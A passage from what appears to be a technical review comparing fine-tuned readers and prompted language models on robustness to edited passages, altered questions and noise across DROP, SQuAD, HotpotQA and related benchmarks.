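| 0.6 billion parameters | 36 | 38 | 40 | 48 |
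| 1.7 billion parameters | 59 | 64 | 58 | 67 |

The smaller model's gain from reinforcement learning is too large for formatting to explain. For the larger model, practice with the format alone produced 5 of the 7 points gained. The remaining 2 points are about the size of the standard error on the scores, so they are little clear evidence of better reasoning. Format practice alone also raised the score of an older model, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, from 2 to 43. READER's recovery on yes/no questions may likewise reflect learning the format rather than better reasoning.

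Other evidence does point to better reasoning. The Qwen3 models improved on generated questions with more steps than any they were trained on, and their written reasoning on CofCA and MuSiQue, another multi-step dataset, contained more of the correct intermediate answers.

*AbstRaL* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to teach models to rewrite maths problems in abstract form and solve them with symbolic tools. This training reduced the accuracy they lost when a problem had different numbers or distracting information. The method resembles Graph2Tree's use of placeholders, which made that model robust to new numbers. Both address changes that don't affect the reasoning a problem requires.

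None of these three studies trains a model on some kinds of altered reading questions and tests it on another. A researcher could easily do this with the rules of Geva and colleagues by leaving out one rule at a time, training a current model on questions altered by the others with each method, and testing it on the missing rule and the expert-written set. Control models trained on the same number of ordinary questions, including yes/no questions, would show how much of any gain came from learning the form of the answer.

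## Testing current language models against fine-tuned readers

TASE, READER and the fine-tuned UnifiedQA were all trained on the training questions of the dataset used to test them. People who use a large language model today usually skip that step and instead give the model a prompt containing the passage, the question, a short instruction and sometimes a few worked examples. The model then writes a reply. Comparing such a model with a fine-tuned reader raises two new problems: how to mark the reply, and whether the model's training data included the test questions.

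### Marking free text

F1 penalises chat models for extra words, so Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Beyond Static Synthetic Noise*, accept any reply that contains a correct answer. They call this rule inclusion match. They checked 468 of its decisions by hand and found that 99.8% of the acceptances and 95.1% of the rejections were right. Numerical questions are riskier, because "Kasay kicked 3 of the 4 field goals" would pass whether the correct answer was 3 or 4.

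A safer method is to get a short final answer first and then compare values. In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) asks models for a final number in a fixed format and accepts any within 0.1% of the correct one. In *Operadic consistency*, Bottman, Liu and Richardson (2026) also compare values on DROP. The same rule also works for fine-tuned readers.

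### Questions the model may have seen

The development questions of SQuAD, DROP and HotpotQA have been public for years, so the web text used to train a language model may include them and their answers. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this could affect their results.

Memorised answers can bias the results in either direction, depending on the perturbation. If a change keeps the answer, a memorised answer is right both times and the model looks robust. If it changes the reasoning, the memorised answer is usually wrong for the new question, so the model looks brittle. One check for memorisation is to ask each question without its passage, although a correct answer may only mean that the fact is well known. Questions written after a model's training are less likely to have been memorised.

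### Passages changed by Wikipedia editors

Wu and colleagues compared 42 models: 16 fine-tuned encoders, four sizes of Flan-T5 and 22 prompted language models. Flan-T5 is the closest of these to UnifiedQA, since it is a text-to-text model trained on many tasks.

They used six datasets with passages from Wikipedia: SQuAD 1.1, SQuAD 2.0, BoolQ, DROP, HotpotQA and TyDi QA. They compared neighbouring versions in each article's edit history to find edited paragraphs. When the older version of a paragraph matched a passage in the dataset, they replaced that passage with the newer version. They kept the new passage only if it still contained the correct answers to at least one question.

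The question, the reasoning and the answer all stay the same, so these results concern a model's ability to keep its answer. Geva and colleagues instead tested a model's ability to change its answer.

The encoders' performance dropped only slightly on SQuAD, with F1 falling by at most 1% on SQuAD 1.1 and about 1.5% on SQuAD 2.0. The largest loss on any group of questions was 3.06%, for one version of ALBERT on the answerable questions in SQuAD 2.0.

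The location of an edit mattered more than its type. The sentence containing the answer was unchanged for 34.5% of the answerable questions that at least one encoder got wrong after the edit, compared with 71.5% of those that every encoder still got right. People could still answer 86% of the edited examples that an encoder got wrong.

### Challenge sets built from encoder errors

To test the other models, Wu and colleagues built two smaller sets, with 234 questions from SQuAD 1.1 and 442 from SQuAD 2.0. For each pair of passages, they worked out which version would have to serve as the original to produce the most encoder failures. They then removed every question on which no encoder had failed. The table shows the share of its original score that each model lost:

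| Models | Score | SQuAD 1.1 set | SQuAD 2.0 set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six of the fine-tuned encoders | F1 | 12–32% | 16–27% |
| Flan-T5, four sizes | F1 | 11–14% | 6–14% |
| 22 prompted language models | inclusion match | 6–17% | 4–28% |

On these sets, the encoders lose between 12% and 32%, and the language models lose 28%. The encoders' 3% loss on ordinary SQuAD therefore does not show that fine-tuned readers are more robust than language models.

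The ranges in the table can't be used to rank the families either, because the questions were selected using the encoders' mistakes. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly both before and after a passage is edited, and its mistakes on the two versions are unrelated. Its overall accuracy hasn't changed, but if a tester keeps only the questions it got right before the edit and wrong after it, its score on those questions falls from 100% to 0. Pooling 16 encoders weakens this effect, because a question is kept if any one of them fails, but the selection still exaggerates the encoders' losses. It affects the other models only to the extent that they make the same mistakes.

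The scoring rules also differ, and the largest loss comes from a very weak model. Falcon-7B fell from 32.8% to 23.5% on the SQuAD 2.0 set, a loss of 9 points, or 28% of its score. More than half the questions in that set have no answer, so a program that called every question unanswerable would score 51%. Eight of the 22 language models scored below 51% even on the original passages. GPT-4o, the strongest of the prompted models on the SQuAD 1.1 set, lost 7.8% on that set and 6.2% on the SQuAD 2.0 set.

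Wu and colleagues also made artificial changes to SQuAD passages without selecting the questions by encoder errors, which allows a fairer comparison. These are some of the relative changes in score on SQuAD 1.1:

| Change to the passage | DeBERTa-large, fine-tuned | Flan-T5, 3 billion | GPT-3.5 | Gemma, 2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words split in two | −7.2% | −5.4% | +0.2% | −12.5% |
| Words replaced with synonyms | −4.0% | −3.8% | −4.1% | −39.9% |
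| Misleading sentence added | −11.5% | −8.1% | −9.2% | −4.6% |
| Whole passage paraphrased | −5.0% | −5.4% | −3.6% | −15.5% |

On three of the four changes, the two prompted models differ from each other far more than GPT-3.5 differs from the fine-tuned reader. Whether a model is prompted or fine-tuned is therefore a poor predictor of how much its performance will drop. The figures for split words and misleading sentences are less reliable than the others, because human checkers often could not give the expected answer after those changes.

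### Edited passages in DROP and HotpotQA

Eleven of the language models also answered questions from the harder datasets. On DROP, the reported changes ranged from a loss of 10% for the smallest Llama 3.2 to a gain of 2% for Falcon3-7B. On HotpotQA, where only the paragraphs containing the evidence changed, no model lost more than 2.4%. The human checkers could still answer about 86% of the DROP examples and 88% of the HotpotQA examples that had caused failures.

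The DROP result may be weak evidence about arithmetic. Wu and colleagues kept passages in which they could still find the correct answer. Sums and counts often don't appear in the text, so this filter probably favoured questions whose answers do. Wu and colleagues report no results for fine-tuned readers on these two datasets, so their results don't compare those readers with language models.

### Edited examples in training and in the prompt

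Wu and colleagues retrained six of the encoders with about 5,300 edited passages added to the training data, which usually improved their scores on edited passages. On the SQuAD 2.0 challenge set, all six gained between 1.5 and 4.5 F1. On the SQuAD 1.1 set, four gained and two lost. Scores on the original passages usually fell. Training on artificial noise, such as swapped letters, also helped and sometimes worked better than training on real edits.

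Adding two examples to the prompt, each with its original and edited passage, reduced the relative loss for five of 12 language models on the SQuAD 1.1 set and seven of 12 on the SQuAD 2.0 set. Some of these reductions did not reflect better performance on edited passages. On the SQuAD 2.0 set, the loss for Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters shrank from 10.3% to 0.5% because its score on the original passages fell from 48.4% to 43.7%, while its score on edited passages stayed at 43.4%. Mistral-7B did improve on edited passages in the SQuAD 1.1 set, from 73.1% to 77.8%, while losing less than a point on the originals.

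The comparison was with prompts that had no examples at all. Two ordinary examples might have had the same effect as two edited ones.

### When a question's conditions change

*RoMQA* (Zhong, Shi and colleagues, 2023), an earlier comparison of fine-tuned and prompted models, comes closer to changing the reasoning. It uses clusters of related questions built from Wikidata, a database of facts. One cluster has questions about classical pianists born in Paris, all pianists born there, and classical pianists born elsewhere. Adding, dropping or negating a condition changes the correct answers, much as removing a step does under the PruneStep rule.

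Each question has many answers, so F1 here measures the overlap between the predicted set p and the correct set g. To measure robustness, Zhong and colleagues take a model's worst score in each cluster Q:

F1_R(Q) = min_i F1(p_i, g_i)

In the easier version of the task, a model receives 100 candidates and decides which ones answer the question. The results on the test set were:

| Model | Evidence supplied | Average F1 | Worst F1 in a cluster |
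|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting every candidate | none | 33.5 | 12.8 |
| OPT (175 billion parameters), prompted with eight examples | none | 38.5 | 15.5 |
| BART-large, fine-tuned | none | 35.5 | 10.2 |
| BART-large, fine-tuned | found by a search system | 63.8 | 37.9 |
| BART-large, fine-tuned | ideal evidence | 95.0 | 83.4 |

Without evidence to read, the fine-tuned model had no advantage, and neither model did much better than accepting every candidate. The fine-tuned model did better only when it was given evidence. Zhong and colleagues didn't give that evidence to the prompted models, so we can't tell from the gap between 63.8 and 38.5 which kind of model reads better.

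The fall from the average to the worst score also needs careful interpretation, because the lowest of several scores is normally below their average. A method that accepts every candidate ignores the question, but its F1 still falls by 20.7 points because some questions have fewer correct candidates than others. BART with a search system falls by 25.9 points, which is only slightly more.

Fine-tuning mattered more when the models had to write answers without a list of candidates. On average, GPT-3 got 12.6% of its first ten answers to each question right after seeing eight examples, while fine-tuned BART got 45.7% right without being given any evidence. On the question each model did worst on in each cluster, the figures were 1.0% and 19.7%. Both models date from 2022 or earlier, so these results are weak evidence about current models.

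### Newer models on DROP's contrast sets

More recently, Gill and colleagues tested language models on the DROP contrast sets that Gardner and colleagues wrote by hand. OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons before it answers, scored 84.3 F1 on the original questions, and Llama 3.3 70B scored 70.9. But o3-mini answered every question correctly in only 53.5% of the sets, and Llama 3.3 in only 35.5%.

A rough calculation suggests that the changed questions were harder for both models than the originals. There are about 1.5 variations per set, so a set has about 2.5 questions including the original. If a model were as accurate on the variations as on the originals, and its mistakes were independent, o3-mini would get about 0.843^2.5, or 65%, of the sets fully right. Llama would get about 42%. Both did worse than that, even though related mistakes usually raise consistency. (The calculation treats F1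 as the share of correct answers, which is roughly true on DROP.)

Part of the difficulty could come from the added steps, which make the questions longer for any model. Testing a fine-tuned reader on the same sets with the same marking would show whether o3-mini handles the added steps better.

Nobody appears to have run current models on the altered questions that Geva and colleagues generated for DROP, HotpotQA and IIRC, or to have repeated their comparison of specialised and unified models with prompted language models.

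### Asking a question whole and in steps

Bottman and colleagues use the same question decompositions for a different test. They ask a model a whole question, then the two simpler questions that make it up, inserting the model's answer to the first simpler question into the second. For example, "Who was First Lady when World War 2 ended?" can become a question about who was president at the time and another about that president's wife. The test measures how far the two final answers agree, so it doesn't need a correct answer.

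Among twelve language models with 4 to 671 billion parameters, those whose own answers agreed more often were also more accurate. The correlation was between 0.86 and 0.94 on each of four datasets, including DROP and HotpotQA. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because two correct answers always agree. But agreement still helped predict which individual answers were correct after Bottman and colleagues accounted for how much a model's answers varied when asked the same question repeatedly.

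The HotpotQA test did not include the passages, so a disagreement could come from a missing fact rather than a failure to combine facts. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026) makes a similar comparison with GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and attributes about 67% of disagreements to gaps in knowledge. Supplying the passages would make the HotpotQA test a better test of reading. It would also make it more like Tang and colleagues' test of older HotpotQA models, in which many correct answers did not depend on correct intermediate answers.

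### Harmless changes that still cost accuracy

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, changed questions from six multiple-choice tests of subjects such as science, mathematics and logic. All the changes were meant to preserve the meaning. The table shows how many percentage points each model lost to the most damaging change of each type, averaged over the six tests:

| Model | Typos, spacing and other word-level changes | Extra characters around the question | Added material, such as personas | Paraphrases |
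|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Word-level changes lowered every model's score by at least 6 points, while paraphrases did little harm except to GPT-5. Picking the most damaging change of each type overstates the typical loss, because some changes will look worse than others by chance alone.

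Romanou and colleagues also measure how much of the variation in a model's results comes from wording. Let Y be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, D the question and P its wording. Then

Var(Y) = Var_D(E_P[Y | D]) + E_D[Var_P(Y | D)]

The first term measures how much easier some questions are than others, and the second measures how often a model's answers to versions of the same question switch between right and wrong. Suppose a model answers one question correctly in all four of its versions and another in two of four. The first term is 0.0625 and the second is 0.125, so wording accounts for two-thirds of the variation. Wording's share was about half for most of the open models and more than a quarter for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. These shares are upper limits, because each model answered each version only once and some answers might have changed without any edit.

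Golsefid's results for school arithmetic are more favourable to strong models. Golsefid generated 4,473 altered versions of 100 problems, in seven groups, and tested four models on them. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 98% of the time on the original problems and still scored at least 96% with paraphrases, misspellings, new formatting or irrelevant text. These scores give more weight to larger changes. Gemini 2.5 Flash was nearly as steady. GPT-4o-mini fell from 89% to 68% when irrelevant sentences were added.

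Contradictory instructions, such as a hint to use the wrong operation or an order to ignore the problem, lowered the scores of all four models. With these instructions, o4-mini scored 87% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 74%. The problem and its answer were unchanged, so the models were following the contradictory instructions rather than misreading the text.

The models did worst on questions with an impossible premise. The three larger models pointed out the problem only 7% to 8% of the time and otherwise usually calculated a number. Tests like that of Geva and colleagues can reward this weakness, because their generated questions can assume the wrong order of events. A model would get full marks for ignoring the mistake and subtracting the dates, and none for pointing it out.

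### Does reasoning before answering help?

Models that reason before answering often score higher, but that doesn't show how much the reasoning contributes to robustness. In Golsefid's study, o4-mini, which was designed for reasoning, was also the most accurate model before any changes. Romanou and colleagues ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so its losses are weak evidence of what it could do with more.

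Claude Opus 4.5 allows a cleaner comparison because Romanou and colleagues tested it with and without written reasoning. Reasoning raised its accuracy, but the average loss caused by typos, missing common words and extra spaces fell only from 2.79 to 2.38 points. A judge model also rated the written reasoning as worse after these changes.

Cleaning up the question first may help more. In *GSM-Noise*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) had models rewrite untidy arithmetic problems before solving them. Prompting models to do this improved results by 2% to 12%, and training them to do it with reinforcement learning improved results by 3% to 25%. Closed models were already more robust to the noise than open ones such as Llama and Qwen.

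None of these comparisons changes the steps needed to reach the answer. DROP's contrast sets often do, and o3-mini was well ahead of Llama 3.3 on them, but the two models differ in much more than whether they reason before answering. Running one model on those sets with and without reasoning would isolate the effect of reasoning.
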